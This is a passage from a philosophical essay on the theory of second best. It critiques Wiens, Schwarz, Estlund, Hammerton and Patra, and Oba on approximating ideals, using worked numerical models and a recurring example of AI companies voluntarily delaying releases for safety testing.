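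Much also depends on what it takes to satisfy a principle. If a single wrongful conviction violates the principle of equal basic liberties, then no large society will ever satisfy it, and the critic's premise is nearly certain. But small violations may do little harm to the policy of approximation. In the three-good example, when the constraint made z twice x, a planner who restored the condition y = z ended up 0.025 short of the best available value, on a scale where the ideal is worth 1. If z has to be only 10 per cent more than x, the same mistake costs her about 0.0007. The theorem applies in both cases, but in the second she could ignore it. So a critic who wants to show that aiming at the ideal does serious harm needs a large and lasting violation, and that is a more controversial prediction. (This relies on a smooth value function. If falling just short of a principle were disastrous,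 a small violation could matter a great deal.)

Wiens's argument is a weaker defence for a lone AI developer than for Rawls. Whether any society will ever satisfy a principle of justice depends on the whole future. Company A only has to predict whether B and C will keep the six-month rule during the next few releases, and it may have good evidence, such as their published plans. If the evidence indicates that they will not, A cannot defend its restraint by saying that pessimism about ideals is unproven.

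### The fallback to approximation

Philosophers who doubt that a society will ever reach their ideal often keep it as a target. They say we do best by satisfying as many of its principles as we can, or by satisfying them as fully as we can. Wiens thinks the theorem removes the support for this fallback, which leaves two ways to defend keeping an ideal as a target. One is to give credible evidence that we can reach it, which means finding out what keeps present arrangements in place and whether any available reform is likely enough to shift them. The other is to estimate where an attempt to get as close as possible would end up, and to show that no feasible alternative is better. This second option makes the ideal unnecessary, as in Barrett's dilemma about benchmarks, because we can choose which society to pursue from the comparison alone.

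Wiens slightly overstates the result when he writes that the theorem leaves us with "no reasonable expectation" that the closest option is the best. Lipsey and Lancaster similarly claimed that meeting more of the conditions is not even likely to be an improvement. Their proof doesn't involve probabilities, so it cannot show what is likely. Similarity to the ideal can still be evidence of value where the two have been correlated in the past.

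The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a different doubt in a blog post, *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*. He notes that the theorem is about the balance between goods and does not show that the best achievable state differs from the ideal in the amount of every good. In the three-good example, the second best had exactly the ideal amount of y. Schwarz then considers measuring closeness only in basic goods, the things that are valuable in themselves. Assuming that these goods are separable and that more of each is always better, he finds it plausible that the closest achievable state is the best one.

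The assumption that more is better is meant to exclude cases like Sen's wine. Schwarz gives an example in which the ideal amount of something is 7 but only amounts below 6 are possible. If the wrong amount can do harm, the best possible amount might be 2 rather than just under 6. He thinks basic goods are not like that, which seems right for goods such as happiness or freedom from pain.

Separability is the more doubtful assumption, for the reasons Goodin gave. But even if both assumptions hold, "closest" is not yet well defined when one good has to be traded for another. Suppose liberty and equality are the only basic goods, the ideal has 10 points of each, and a point of liberty is worth three times as much as a point of equality. One society has 8 points of liberty and 5 of equality, and another has 6 of liberty and 9 of equality. The second is closer to the ideal, since it falls short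 by a total of 5 points and the first by 7. But the first is better, with a value of 29 against 27.

If we counted each missing point of liberty three times, the first society would also be closer to the ideal. But to choose that weight, we need to know how much liberty is worth compared with equality, and anyone who knows that can rank the two societies without mentioning the ideal.

Schwarz's claim holds without any weights when one option has at least as much of every basic good as another and more of at least one. The first option is then both closer to the ideal and better. Company A's restraint would be such a case if it lowered the risk from A's own models and made nothing else worse.

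## Wiens's model society of freedom, equality and security

Goodin held that a change of circumstances should change our policies and institutions but not the ideals behind them. Wiens calls this the conventional wisdom about the second best, and he tries to refute it in his paper on the generality of the theorem. He argues that the theorem also applies to the principles that describe an ideal society. For example, if a society will not strike the ideal balance between freedom and security, it should not necessarily strike the ideal balance between freedom and equality, even when it could.

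Lipsey and Lancaster's proof applies equally to values and to fruit. Wiens uses it to model a kind of reasoning that he thinks Rawls and the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen may have relied on. Someone who reasons this way imagines many possible societies, compares how far each realises several values, and describes the best one as a set of principles.

### Three values and what they cost

Freedom (f) is the extent to which people may act as they see fit without government coercion. Security (s) is law and order, which includes people's physical safety and their confidence that others will keep contracts. Equality (e) concerns income and wealth. Wiens measures it as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. All three run from 0 to 1, and the value of a society is their product:

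F = e × f × s

The three values therefore count equally, and a society that completely lacks one of them is worth nothing. Wiens wants a simple function that some people could accept and that fits the proof, and he doesn't claim that it is the right way to value societies.

No society can have all three in full. The possible combinations are those for which

f + e²s² = 1

A society with complete freedom can raise the product of equality and security from 0 to 0.1 by giving up only 0.01 of its freedom. Further gains of the same size require giving up more freedom, and raising the product from 0.9 to 1 requires giving up 0.19. Wiens leaves open the source of these trade-offs. They might reflect how people behave, or the values might conflict by their nature.

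The ideal society is the one with the highest value that the constraint allows. Wiens finds that it has f ≈ 0.67 and e = s ≈ 0.76.

### Level principles and ratio principles

Wiens describes this ideal in two ways. A *level principle* specifies how much of a value a society should realise. "Freedom should be at two thirds of its maximum" is a level principle in the model, and a more familiar one is that every citizen's basic needs should be met. A *ratio principle* specifies the balance between two values. One of his everyday examples is that a society should meet basic material needs before it turns to equalising political rights. The model has two ratio principles:

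f/s = 2se² and f/e = 2es²

These are the proportionality conditions from the 1956 proof, with values in place of goods. The left side of the first equation is how much freedom a little more security is worth, and the right side is how much freedom the society must give up to get it. Both sides are about 0.88 at the ideal, so an extra 0.01 of security is worth about 0.0088 of freedom and requires giving up the same amount. The society therefore gains nothing by trading one for the other.

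Ratio principles look like much safer guides than level principles when the ideal is out of reach. Daoust (2024) applies the theorem to the theory of knowledge in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, and uses the example of a party to explain why. Ideally, 100 guests come and there are 100 pieces of cake. If nobody comes, baking 100 pieces would match the ideal amount but would obviously be a mistake. A host who instead keeps to the ideal ratio of one piece per guest would correctly bake nothing. Daoust thinks the theorem is interesting because it identifies conditions under which even this more sensible approximation fails.

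Obstacles to the ideal can also concern either levels or ratios. A *level constraint* limits how much of one value a society can realise, and a *ratio constraint* prevents it from achieving the ideal balance between two values.

### Three departures from the ideal

Wiens begins with a ratio constraint. Suppose something forces the society to have

f/s = 4se²

so that freedom is worth only half as much, relative to security, as it would have to be for the two to be in balance. The best remaining society has f = 0.8 and an equality and security whose product is about 0.45. Many combinations will do, such as e = 0.5 with s ≈ 0.89, or e = 0.75 with s ≈ 0.6. Wiens concludes that the society should also abandon the ideal balance between freedom and equality, although he says that nothing prevents it from keeping that balance.

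In his next case, the society faces no ratio constraint, but it must give up more freedom for equality and security than it did in the ideal, so the constraint becomes f + 2e²s² = 1. The best society still has f ≈ 0.67, while e and s both fall to about 0.64. Wiens thinks this is what we would have expected. Equality and security now require giving up more freedom, so the society should have less of them, and the best balance still depends on how much of one value it must give up to get more of another.

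In the remaining case, a level constraint, the costs are again those of the ideal, but equality cannot rise above 0.6. Freedom stays at about 0.67 and security rises to about 0.96. According to Wiens, the cap forces a change in the balance between freedom and equality, but the ideal principle for freedom and security still holds. This does not surprise him either, since the society makes up for its lack of equality with more security and has no reason to change the balance between freedom and security, the two values the cap does not limit.

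He concludes that only a ratio constraint sets off the theorem's warning, and not, as political theorists often suppose, any obstacle to an ideal.

The table gives his results. Wiens does not report the overall values, which come from multiplying his figures for e, f and s.

| Case | f | e | s | e × s | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.385 |
| Forced freedom-to-security ratio (one of many solutions) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.358 |
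| Equality and security cost twice as much | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.272 |
| Equality capped at 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.385 |

### Why the example fails

The last row looks odd. Capping equality well below its ideal level has cost the society nothing.

This happens because equality and security appear in both of Wiens's formulas only as the product es. If we call that product p, the value is fp and the constraint is f + p² = 1. The ideal has p ≈ 0.58, and any equality and security with that product are equally good. So the model has many ideal societies, of which the one with e = s ≈ 0.76 is just the most symmetrical. The society with e = 0.6 and s ≈ 0.96, which Wiens presents as the best one under the cap, is also ideal and satisfies both of the ideal ratio principles. Its ratio of freedom to equality is 1.11 instead of 0.88, but 2es² has risen to 1.11 as well.

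The case of the forced ratio has a worse problem. Multiply the first ratio principle by s and the second by e, and both become

f = 2e²s²

The model therefore has only one ratio principle, written in two ways. The forced ratio is equivalent to f = 4e²s², so a society that violates the principle for freedom and security by definition also violates the one for freedom and equality. Wiens is wrong that nothing prevents the society from keeping the balance between freedom and equality.

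Together with the original constraint, the forced ratio also fixes f at 0.8 and p at about 0.45, and every society that meets both conditions has the same value, 0.358. The model does not illustrate the theorem, because it contains no society that keeps the second ideal balance and is worse off for doing so.

These equations come from Wiens's May 2019 manuscript. The journal *Philosophers' Imprint* published the paper in 2020. Wiens lists corrections to two of his other works but none to this one.

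The model fails because it has only two independent quantities, f and p, and a second-best problem usually needs three.

### Examples that do work

Wiens's general claim still holds, because it rests on Lipsey and Lancaster's proof and not on this example. The earlier example with value xyz illustrates the claim if we read x, y and z as freedom, equality and security. When z had to be twice x, the planner could still have kept y equal to z, as in the ideal, but did better by setting y at 1.

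A small change also repairs Wiens's own model. Suppose equality and security each have their own cost, so that the constraint is

f + e² + s² = 1

The ideal society then has 0.5 of each value and is worth 0.125. Its ratio principles are f = 2e² and f = 2s², which really are different. If freedom is forced to be 4s² instead of 2s², the society can still satisfy f = 2e² by choosing f ≈ 0.57, e ≈ 0.53 and s ≈ 0.38, which makes it worth about 0.1154. But it does better with f = 0.6, e = 0.5 and s ≈ 0.39, which makes it worth about 0.1162. This is what Wiens wanted to show, although keeping to f = 2e² would lose less than 1 per cent of the available value.

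Daoust has another example that works, with apples, bananas and cherries. The fruits are worth more in combination because welfare is the sum of the products of each pair, ab + bc + ca. The ideal allocation has about 0.67 each of bananas and cherries and 0.58 of apples, for a welfare of 1.218. Daoust then forces apples and cherries out of balance. The best remaining allocation has 0.33 of apples, 0.63 of bananas and 0.95 of cherries, for a welfare of 1.108. Keeping bananas and cherries equal would still satisfy the other ideal condition, but welfare would be at most about 1.097.

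So the theorem does apply to principles, but this damages Goodin's position less than it seems to. The formula for value, F, stays the same throughout Wiens's cases. Someone who values freedom, equality and security as F describes still does so when the ideal becomes unreachable. Only the advice about how much of each to realise changes. Wiens says that his principles are mid-level, below the basic values and above the design of institutions, and he leaves open whether the most basic principles have a second-best problem of their own. If Goodin's "fundamental values" are what F represents, they are as constant as he said. He was wrong only if he also meant that the right balance between them is constant.

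### How much a cap can change

Wiens's claim about caps is also true in the repaired model. If equality cannot rise above 0.3, the best society has f ≈ 0.61 and s ≈ 0.55. This time the cap lowers the value, from 0.125 to about 0.100. The principle for freedom and equality fails, but the one for freedom and security, f = 2s², still holds.

The reason is general. Call the capped value 1 and the others 2 and 3, with β as the price of using up what is scarce, as in the 1956 proof. The cap adds a term to the condition for value 1 only, so

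F₂ = βG₂ and F₃ = βG₃

and dividing one by the other gives

F₂/F₃ = G₂/G₃

which is the condition that held in the ideal. (This assumes that neither of the other two values runs into a limit of its own. In Wiens's original model, capping equality at 0.5 would push security up against its maximum of 1, and the condition for freedom and security would fail as well.)

A forced ratio is different because it adds a term for both of the values it involves, and sometimes for a third.

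But the rule that still holds under a cap is about small changes, and the amounts that satisfy it may be very different from the ideal ones. Suppose a government has 10 units of money to divide between libraries and clinics, and libraries are worth more when more people can read. Let the total value be x√y + √z, where x is the level of literacy, y is spending on libraries and z is spending on clinics. If the ideal level of literacy is 3, the government should spend 9 on libraries and 1 on clinics. If literacy cannot rise above one third, it should spend 1 on libraries and 9 on clinics. In both cases the last unit of money does as much good in a library as in a clinic, so the ideal condition holds. But if the government copied the ideal budget under the literacy cap, it would achieve a value of 2 instead of 3.33.

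Wiens's claim that a level constraint leads only to the adjustments we would expect should not reassure anyone who plans to approximate an ideal. The adjustments are predictable to someone who knows how the values interact and what it takes to achieve them. Someone who knows only what the ideal society looks like could get them badly wrong, and in the library example this mistake does far more damage than the ones that the ratio constraints caused above. A lone AI developer therefore needs to know more than which kind of constraint its rivals impose.

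The surviving condition is also little help without that knowledge, because applying it requires both formulas, and anyone who has both can work out the best society directly. Wiens (2024) goes further in *The Best and the Rest*, arguing that a model of an ideal society gives us no reason to accept one principle over another.

### Schwarz's reply

Schwarz accepts the theorem but thinks that the best achievable state may still be the closest to the ideal, as long as we measure closeness in basic goods. He assumes that these goods are separable, so the value of a state is a sum with one term for each:

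V = V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ)

Suppose that in the ideal every term is as large as it can be, but no achievable state is like that. We should then make the total as large as we can, even if this means accepting less from one good to get more from others. The total falls short of the ideal by the sum of the shortfalls in the separate terms, so the achievable state with the smallest total shortfall is both the closest to the ideal in value and the best. To say the same about closeness in the amounts of the goods, Schwarz needs his other assumption, that more of a basic good is always better.

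Schwarz also suggests that the theorem does not concern basic goods, because Lipsey and Lancaster assume that their quantities are not separable. This goes too far, because the same problem can arise with separable goods. In the xyz example, the goods are separable and more of each is always better, yet the forced ratio between x and z still made it a mistake to keep y equal to z.

His claim about closeness depends on what the ideal is like, though not on this point. Schwarz's ideal has as much as possible of every basic good. The ideals of Wiens and of Lipsey and Lancaster are compromises in which more of one good would have meant less of another, so a state that falls short of such an ideal in one respect can exceed it in another. Schwarz himself thinks that the proof needs these trade-offs.

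Suppose liberty and equality are the only basic goods, and the ideal compromise gets 10 points of value from each. One achievable society gets 9 points from each, and another gets 7 from liberty and 12 from equality. The second society is better, with 19 points against 18. It is also further from the ideal, because it differs by a total of 5 points and the first differs by only 2. Giving liberty and equality different weights would not change this, because the points already measure value. Schwarz could count the extra 2 points of equality as making the second society closer to the ideal, but then "closer" would just mean "better".

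An industry in which all three AI companies keep the six-month rule is a compromise of this kind. The testing makes the models safer, but people have to wait longer to use them.

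## Estlund's pills and the fallacy of approximation

Lipsey and Lancaster's proof concerns quantities that can change gradually, and Schwarz summarises it by treating the features of an ideal as continuous variables. But many features are all-or-nothing. A country either has a written constitution or lacks one, and an AI company either gives a new model to outside testers before selling it or does not. In *Utopophobia*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2019) uses a medical example that works for these features too.

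A doctor prescribes three pills, but the patient can get only two of them. Taking those two may be worse than taking none, even though it is closer to the full prescription, because the missing pill might be the one that stops the others from damaging the patient's liver.

Hammerton and Patra adapt the case to two pills. Pill A suppresses a critical heart condition, and pill B relieves the debilitating side effects of pill A. If the pharmacy has run out of A, the patient has no reason to take B, since he has no side effects to relieve. If it has run out of B, taking A alone may be a mistake. A doctor prescribes another patient a rub for his sprained ankle and drops for his dry eyes. If the pharmacy has no drops, the patient should still use the rub.

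Each patient can have only one of the two remedies in his ideal treatment, so counting remedies leads to the same advice for both patients. But the rub works just as well without the drops, while the heart pill does not work as well without pill B. Two features *interact* when the value of one depends on whether the other is present or how much of it there is. The two pills interact in this sense, unlike the rub and the drops.

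### The Superset principle

If someone takes pill A alone because one remedy is closer to two than none, they are relying on a principle that Estlund calls *Superset*. Under this principle, if a set of conditions is valuable, adding more of its conditions to any selection from it, even an empty one, always makes the outcome more valuable.

Three pills allow eight combinations, from none to all three. In 19 pairs of these combinations, one contains every pill in the other plus at least one more, and Superset implies that the larger combination is always better. If the doctor is right that the full prescription is best, this is correct for the 7 pairs that compare all three pills with something less. The other 12 compare one incomplete treatment with another, or with no treatment, and the doctor's advice does not settle any of them. Estlund defines the *fallacy of approximation* as inferring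 these further comparisons from the value of the complete set.

Superset is meant to hold for every valuable set of conditions, so a single counterexample refutes it. The pills are a counterexample as long as taking A and B together is better than taking neither, and taking A alone is worse than taking neither. The example doesn't need a theorem, a formula for value, or small changes in dose. It doesn't need an ideal either, since the same mistake is possible with any good combination of conditions that someone uses as a model.

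The argument that company A's restraint is good because it resembles the ideal also relies on Superset. On this argument, since it is best if A, B and C all keep the six-month rule, it must be better for one of them to keep it than for none to. But this is one of the 12 comparisons that the value of the full set doesn't settle. The answer depends on whether A's restraint is more like the heart pill or the ankle rub.

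A similar mistake can arise in reasoning about what someone ought to do. Estlund (2020), in *Precis of Utopophobia*, describes Professor Procrastinate, who ought to accept an invitation to review a book and then write the review, but who will not write it even if he accepts. Estlund argues that it does not follow that the professor ought to accept, since accepting would only make things worse. Likewise, a society might be required to build certain institutions and comply with them, but if its members won't comply, it may be wrong to build them. An example would be a tax office that relies entirely on honest declarations in a country where nearly everyone lies about their income.

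Unlike the patient, the professor could supply the missing part himself. Estlund holds that the professor still violates a requirement to accept and write, and that the advice to decline applies only because he is going to violate it. In *Replies to critics* (2020), Estlund says the same about principles of justice. They apply to an unjust society as part of what it ought to do, but they do not necessarily require it to carry out that part without the rest.

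Estlund can reject approximation and still defend ideals because he denies that understanding true justice must have practical value, even by giving societies an arrangement to approximate. His main claim in *Utopophobia* is that a theory of justice can be true even if no society will ever live up to it.

*The Epistemology of Second Best* (*Texas Law Review*, 2022) quotes the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, who calls this mistake a "fallacy of division". The fallacy is to infer that, if it would be best for every part of an institutional system to take its ideal value, it would be best for each part taken singly. The article describes two lessons that writers usually draw from the theory of second best. One is to be less optimistic about moves that look like progress toward an ideal, and the other is to consider adding a deliberate error to offset an existing one. The patient who leaves pill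 A in its box because he has no pill B is applying the second lesson.

### What the theorem does not prove

Before Estlund, philosophers usually took the 1956 theorem to show that approximation is a fallacy. Hammerton and Patra argue that it cannot show this by itself, because it compares the conditions of one maximum with those of another, without reference to approximation. Anyone who wants to use it against a way of reasoning must first say what that reasoning is, and Hammerton and Patra find no attempt before Estlund's to do so without relying on the theorem.

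Hammerton and Patra also point out that the proof requires a smooth value function, and claim that the function must not be separable. In many ordinary cases we don't know whether a value function meets these requirements. Suppose someone wants to stop drinking, and experts advise him to attend Alcoholics Anonymous, avoid his drinking friends and get rid of his whisky. The nearest meeting is too far away, so he does the other two things. This seems sensible, but we can't tell from the story whether the three measures contribute independently. Hammerton and Patra conclude that the theorem at best identifies one kind of situation in which reasoning by approximation is invalid.

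They are right about smoothness, but their claim about separability is too strong. It holds for their simplified version of the theorem, in which one quantity is stuck at the wrong level. If each quantity adds its value independently and the quantities don't compete for resources, the best level of the other quantity stays the same. The claim fails for the stuck ratio in Lipsey and Lancaster's proof, as the example with value xyz showed.

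Hammerton and Patra are also a little unfair to Goodin when they say he misread the theorem. In his 2012 essay, he attributed to Lipsey and Lancaster the view that the second best necessarily differs from the ideal, and defended the weaker view that it need not resemble the ideal. The overstatement originated with Lipsey and Lancaster, whose best-known sentence makes the stronger claim.

### A retirement contribution that falls $100 short

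Hammerton and Patra think Estlund's account is better than the earlier ones but still too narrow. One of their complaints is that Superset deals with conditions that are present or absent, while people also approximate by degrees.

In their example, a financial adviser tells a client that an extra contribution to her retirement fund is worth making only if the government matches it, and recommends $1,000. When the time comes, the client has only $900, and she pays it in because it is close to $1,000. Whether this was wise depends on the government's policy. A continuous policy matches whatever she pays, up to $1,000. A discontinuous policy pays a flat $1,000 to anyone who contributes at least that much, and nothing to anyone else.

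If a dollar locked up until retirement is worth, say, 80 cents to her today, her gain or loss is 80 per cent of what ends up in the fund, minus what she paid in.

| Contribution | Gain with continuous matching | Gain with matching only from $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $500 | $300 | −$100 |
| $900 | $540 | −$180 |
| $1,000 | $600 | $600 |

With continuous matching, she should get as close to $1,000 as she can. If the matching starts only at $1,000, the closest amount she can afford is the worst one, so she should pay nothing.

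The example does not depend on the jump at $1,000. If the government phased in its payment evenly between contributions of $950 and $1,000, her gain would change continuously, but paying $900 would still be a mistake, because her gain would not rise at every step toward the ideal amount.

Hammerton and Patra say that Superset cannot describe this mistake, because there is no natural way to see a $900 contribution as a smaller contribution plus a further condition. A defender of Estlund could try treating the $1,000 as ten conditions, one for each $100 paid. Paying $900 then meets nine of them, and Superset wrongly implies that nine are better than none. Hammerton and Patra would probably call this contrived, but it shows how the case resembles the pills. When matching starts at $1,000, each $100 is worth contributing only if the other nine are contributed too.

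The same device is less useful for Hammerton and Patra's next example. Someone's ideal car is cheap, safe and any colour but blue. Given two cheap, safe cars, he chooses a red one over an indigo one because indigo is nearly blue. He is reasoning by approximation, but the red car is not the indigo car with something added. They think Estlund's focus on counting conditions obscures the comparisons of similarity that people are making.

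They also object that his account leaves too little room for approximation to be reasonable. On that account, the reasoner sees that one option meets more of the conditions than another, assumes Superset, and deduces that the first option is better. Since Superset is false as a general principle, the argument always fails. Estlund could replace it with narrower principles, such as that a car is safer than another if it has all of the other's safety features and one more. But a single exception would make a narrow principle false, even if it were right about nearly every car. And anyone who knows that such a principle has no exceptions probably knows enough to compare the cars directly, without asking which is closer to an ideal.

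### From closest to best

Hammerton and Patra's alternative starts with someone who wants to rank options but doesn't know exactly what makes them valuable. Their example is ranking four paintings by price: a large late Van Gogh, a smaller late one, an early one of a size in between, and a Vermeer. We know that artist, period and size affect the price, but not how they combine. So we choose observable properties we believe are relevant, compare how similar the paintings are in them, and treat the resulting order as evidence about price.

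They call this *relevant descriptive similarity*. One option counts as closer to the ideal than another only if it has every relevant property to at least the same degree and at least one to a greater degree. This test often can't rank two options. If one country holds regular elections but bans protests, and another allows protests but holds no elections, neither counts as closer to full democracy.

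The account separates two errors that Goodin's discussion of the car conflated. A buyer may be wrong about which car is closest to the ideal, or he may be right about that and wrongly infer that the closest car is the best. Hammerton and Patra think the buyer who picks the Ford makes the first error. The Ford is less luxurious than the Mercedes, so it is not closer to the Rolls-Royce in every property that matters to him. They advise him to ignore age and colour and compare the cars by luxury alone. This leads him to the right car, but only because he already knows that luxury matters more to him than age or colour.

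The saver who pays $900 when matching starts at $1,000 makes the second error. Of the amounts she can afford, $900 is the closest to $1,000, so measuring the distance more carefully would not help her. She needs to find out how the government's payment depends on hers.

Whether it is reasonable to infer that the option closest to the ideal is the best depends on how well similarity and value go together. Hammerton and Patra write α for the probability that the order by value is the same as the order by similarity. If a foundry sells plain pieces of gold in various shapes, the heavier piece is always worth more, so α is 1. A heavier piece of gold jewellery is usually worth more, so weight is good evidence of value, but it is not conclusive because good craftsmanship can make up for a lack of weight. Weight is almost useless for ranking a new gold coin, a sovereign from 1837, an intricate modern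 necklace and a bangle that had belonged to Princess Diana.

This is how they avoid the problem that anyone who knows enough to trust approximation doesn't need it. A buyer can know that weight is a fairly good guide to the price of jewellery without knowing how to price a necklace.

They expect α to be high when each relevant property makes an option better and the properties do not interact. In one of their cases, a doctor sends a patient two bottles of pills for two minor, unrelated conditions, and the patient loses the instructions. He reasons that unrelated conditions need separate treatments, so taking both medicines is best and taking one is better than taking neither. His inference is sound, though not certain, because he knows something about the conditions. A patient whose doctor prescribed two pills without saying what they were for could reach the same ranking by assuming that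 only the number of pills matters, but he would have much less reason to trust it.

By the same standard, they reject the inference that an economy with more competitive markets is more efficient, because prices depend on one another. They do not estimate α for political institutions, where interactions are harder to observe than a pill's side effects.

### When a part does harm

An interaction between the parts of an ideal does not by itself make approximating it a mistake. Pill A treats a critical heart condition, and a patient might reasonably prefer debilitating side effects to heart failure. Suppose that pill A adds 8 points to his health when he takes it with pill B, that pill B does nothing on its own, and that without B, the side effects of A lower his health by s points. Taking pill A alone then changes his health by 8 − s points. If s is 3, he should still take pill A, though he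 gains less than he would with both pills. If s is 10, pill A alone leaves him 2 points worse off than no treatment.

In general, if v stands for the value of a combination, the interaction between A and B is

[v(A and B) − v(B)] − [v(A) − v(neither)]

The first bracket is what A adds when B is present, and the second is what A adds when B is absent. Doing A alone is worse than doing neither exactly when the interaction is larger than the first bracket. Here the interaction is s and the first bracket is 8.

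Some interactions even favour approximation. A second smoke alarm adds less to a small flat than the first, so each alarm is worth more without the other. Someone who can't afford the ideal two alarms therefore has all the more reason to buy one. Approximation can fail only when the parts of an ideal depend strongly on each other for their value. Estlund calls this "strong negative synergy".

A critic can therefore use the pills to show that resemblance to the ideal does not guarantee that company A's restraint is better than nothing. To show that the restraint is worse than nothing, the critic needs facts about the three companies which establish that A's six months of testing do harm on balance. For example, A's customers might buy a less safe model from B in the meantime, and those sales might add more risk than A's testing removes. It is not enough to show that the testing achieves less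 when B and C carry on than it would if all three companies waited.

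## Reform towards the German economic model and the defence of approximation

The patient and the car buyer each make a single choice, whereas governments reform institutions over decades and can often reverse a reform that goes badly. Oba (2024), in *Is Approximation of an Ideal Defensible?*, argues that political philosophers have given up on approximation too quickly, partly because their examples are all single choices. He defends it as a *default strategy*, under which a society should first consider the available option most like the ideal and adopt it unless there is credible evidence against doing so.

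### Four strengths of warning

Oba distinguishes four things that a critic might mean by warning against approximation.

1. Very strong: approximating an ideal never brings about the best available outcome.
2. Strong: it is likely to fail to bring it about.
3. Moderate: it occasionally fails to.
4. Weak: it does not necessarily bring it about.

The weak warning is hard to deny, but Oba thinks it has little bearing on policy, just as governments do not plan for an alien invasion merely because one is possible. The strong warning would rule out approximation as a default, and the moderate one would at least make it look unreliable. Oba complains that the critics prove the weak warning but write as if they had proved a stronger one. Goodin claims only that the second best need not resemble the ideal, but he also writes of "firm cautions", and Wiens writes of a "stiff" warning. Estlund says we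 cannot assume that approximation is even probably an appropriate goal, which, as Oba notes, is not the same as calling it probably inappropriate.

The complaint is partly fair, since none of these critics has estimated how often approximation fails. But the comparison with aliens makes approximation look safer than we know it to be. We can ignore the possibility of an invasion because nothing like it has ever happened. We have no similar record of societies improving every time they moved closer to an ideal of justice, so nobody knows whether the failure rate is high or low. A critic who only wants to stop people from treating resemblance to an ideal as sufficient evidence of improvement doesn't need to know the rate.

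Oba wants critics who defend the moderate warning to produce examples that are common in politics and hard to avoid. He thinks the car and the wine are neither, because a buyer who knows that he wants luxury will not be misled by silver paint. He takes a more political example from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff. Under Ronald Dworkin's theory of equality, people are responsible for their choices, but only against a background of equal resources. A government that adopted only the part about responsibility, which is easier to put into practice, might end up with Thatcherism. Oba replies that nobody who understood Dworkin would do this, because Dworkin values responsibility as an expression of equal concern for everyone. That is true of a careful reader of Dworkin, but politicians who like the easy part of an ideal may ignore the rest.

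### A series of reforms

Oba imagines Americans agreeing that their ideal is German co-determination, in which employees elect some members of the boards that supervise large companies. They have no prospect of copying it fully, but they can pass a series of reforms that make American institutions more and more like German ones. Oba assumes a correlation of roughly 0.7 between the institutions' likeness to the German ones and their value, where 1 would mean that the two rise exactly in line and 0 that they are unrelated. He says that a single reform may then make things worse, but that the citizens can reasonably expect the whole series to bring a significant improvement.

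In a simple model, each reform makes the country one unit more like Germany and improves it by 0.7 units on average, with individual effects following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.71. (This is the spread left by a correlation of 0.7 between likeness and value when each is measured in its own standard deviations.) About one reform in six then does harm. But if the reforms succeed or fail independently, better and worse results partly cancel out, and after four reforms the chance that the country is worse off than when it started is only about 1 in 40.

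Oba adds that the correlation only has to be better than chance for reform to go in the right direction over time. But with a correlation of 0.1, it takes about 380 reforms in the model to reduce the chance of ending up worse off to 1 in 40, and few countries can wait for that many.

Whether the reforms succeed or fail independently matters just as much. American reforms might all fail for the same reason, for example because worker directors achieve little without strong unions to support them. In the extreme case where all the reforms succeed or fail together, the chance of ending up worse off stays at one in six however many the country passes.

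### Where the correlation would come from

Oba admits that it is extremely difficult to know how high such a correlation is. He suggests starting with common sense: workers' bargaining power seems important to the German model, a culture of punctuality probably isn't, and speaking German definitely isn't. Beyond that, reformers should concentrate on features they have some causal reason to connect with value. Both shared features and similar patterns count. For example, a wine drinker should compare the balance of acidity and sweetness in two wines, not just check that both are red.

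The German example makes this look easier than it usually is. Economists can study how German companies work and compare them with companies elsewhere. But nobody has observed a society that satisfies Rawls's principles, the sort of ideal Oba mainly wants to defend approximating. All the evidence comes from societies far from that ideal, and a correlation among them may not hold closer to it.

Estimating the correlation also requires judging how good various partly reformed societies are, and anyone who can do that could compare the next two proposals in the same way. Hammerton and Patra's jewellery buyer avoids this problem because he or she can learn from many pieces with known prices. But few countries have moved part of the way towards any one ideal of justice, and people disagree about how well those countries have done.

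Oba expects the correlation to improve as reforms accumulate, because similar institutions tend to reinforce each other. This may be right about the later reforms, but the same tendency could make the early ones go badly. American institutions also reinforce each other, so the first German institution introduced would lack its usual partners and might disrupt the American ones around it. Likeness to the German model would then be least reliable as a guide at the beginning, when the reformers have the least experience to correct it.

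### Bundling what interacts

Oba deals with interactions by assessing the interacting items together. Since education, health and employment affect one another, a government should treat them as one item and ask how close the whole bundle is to the ideal. Estlund's patient should likewise count his pills as a single treatment.

Bundling prevents the mistake of thinking that half the pills amount to half a cure, but it can cause the opposite mistake. Part of a bundle may be worth having by itself, like the heart pill when its side effects are mild. A reformer who bundled seats on company boards with strong unions would see no progress in getting the seats alone, even if they helped workers. Bundling would be right if the seats did harm without the unions. So to decide whether to bundle, the reformer has to know what board seats are worth without strong unions, which is what likeness to the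 German model was supposed to help her judge.

Bundles also tend to grow. In *The Bioethics of Second Best*, Goodin (2012) discusses dividing a problem among separate departments. This works if the parts hardly affect one another, but he doubts that many social problems are like that. For example, good public housing keeps people out of hospital, but the savings appear in a different department's budget. The Canadian province of Prince Edward Island made regional authorities responsible for both health and community services, without obvious success. Infectious diseases and pollution also cross national borders, and Goodin remarks that dealing with all the interactions in a global problem would take a world government.

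Oba could reply that reformers only need to bundle the features that interact most strongly. That is sensible, but reformers would have to know which features those are. If they bundled everything that interacts, the bundle might include the whole ideal. A society would then either have the ideal or not, and no available option would be closer to it than another.

### Likeness as a way of getting there

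Oba also offers a defence of approximation that holds even if resembling the ideal improves nothing now. Existing institutions tend to make similar ones easier to set up, so a society that resembles the ideal may reach it more easily. It may also learn more about what the ideal involves.

Oba illustrates the first point with three welfare schemes. Suppose the best is a universal basic income, which pays everyone the same amount, the second best is the German welfare state, and the third best is a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes through the tax system. The negative income tax resembles a basic income more than the German system does. Replacing the German system with a negative income tax would make things worse for now, but it might make a basic income feasible. Oba would accept the loss if the gains in feasibility and knowledge were large enough.

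This treats the ideal as a target rather than a benchmark, so it depends on forecasting where the reform will lead. A partial reform can also block the rest of the programme. Barrett mentions a worry that a country which opens its borders first may lose public support for a generous welfare state, even if having both would be best. Similarly, a negative income tax might satisfy voters who would otherwise campaign for a basic income.

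### Gaus's rugged landscape

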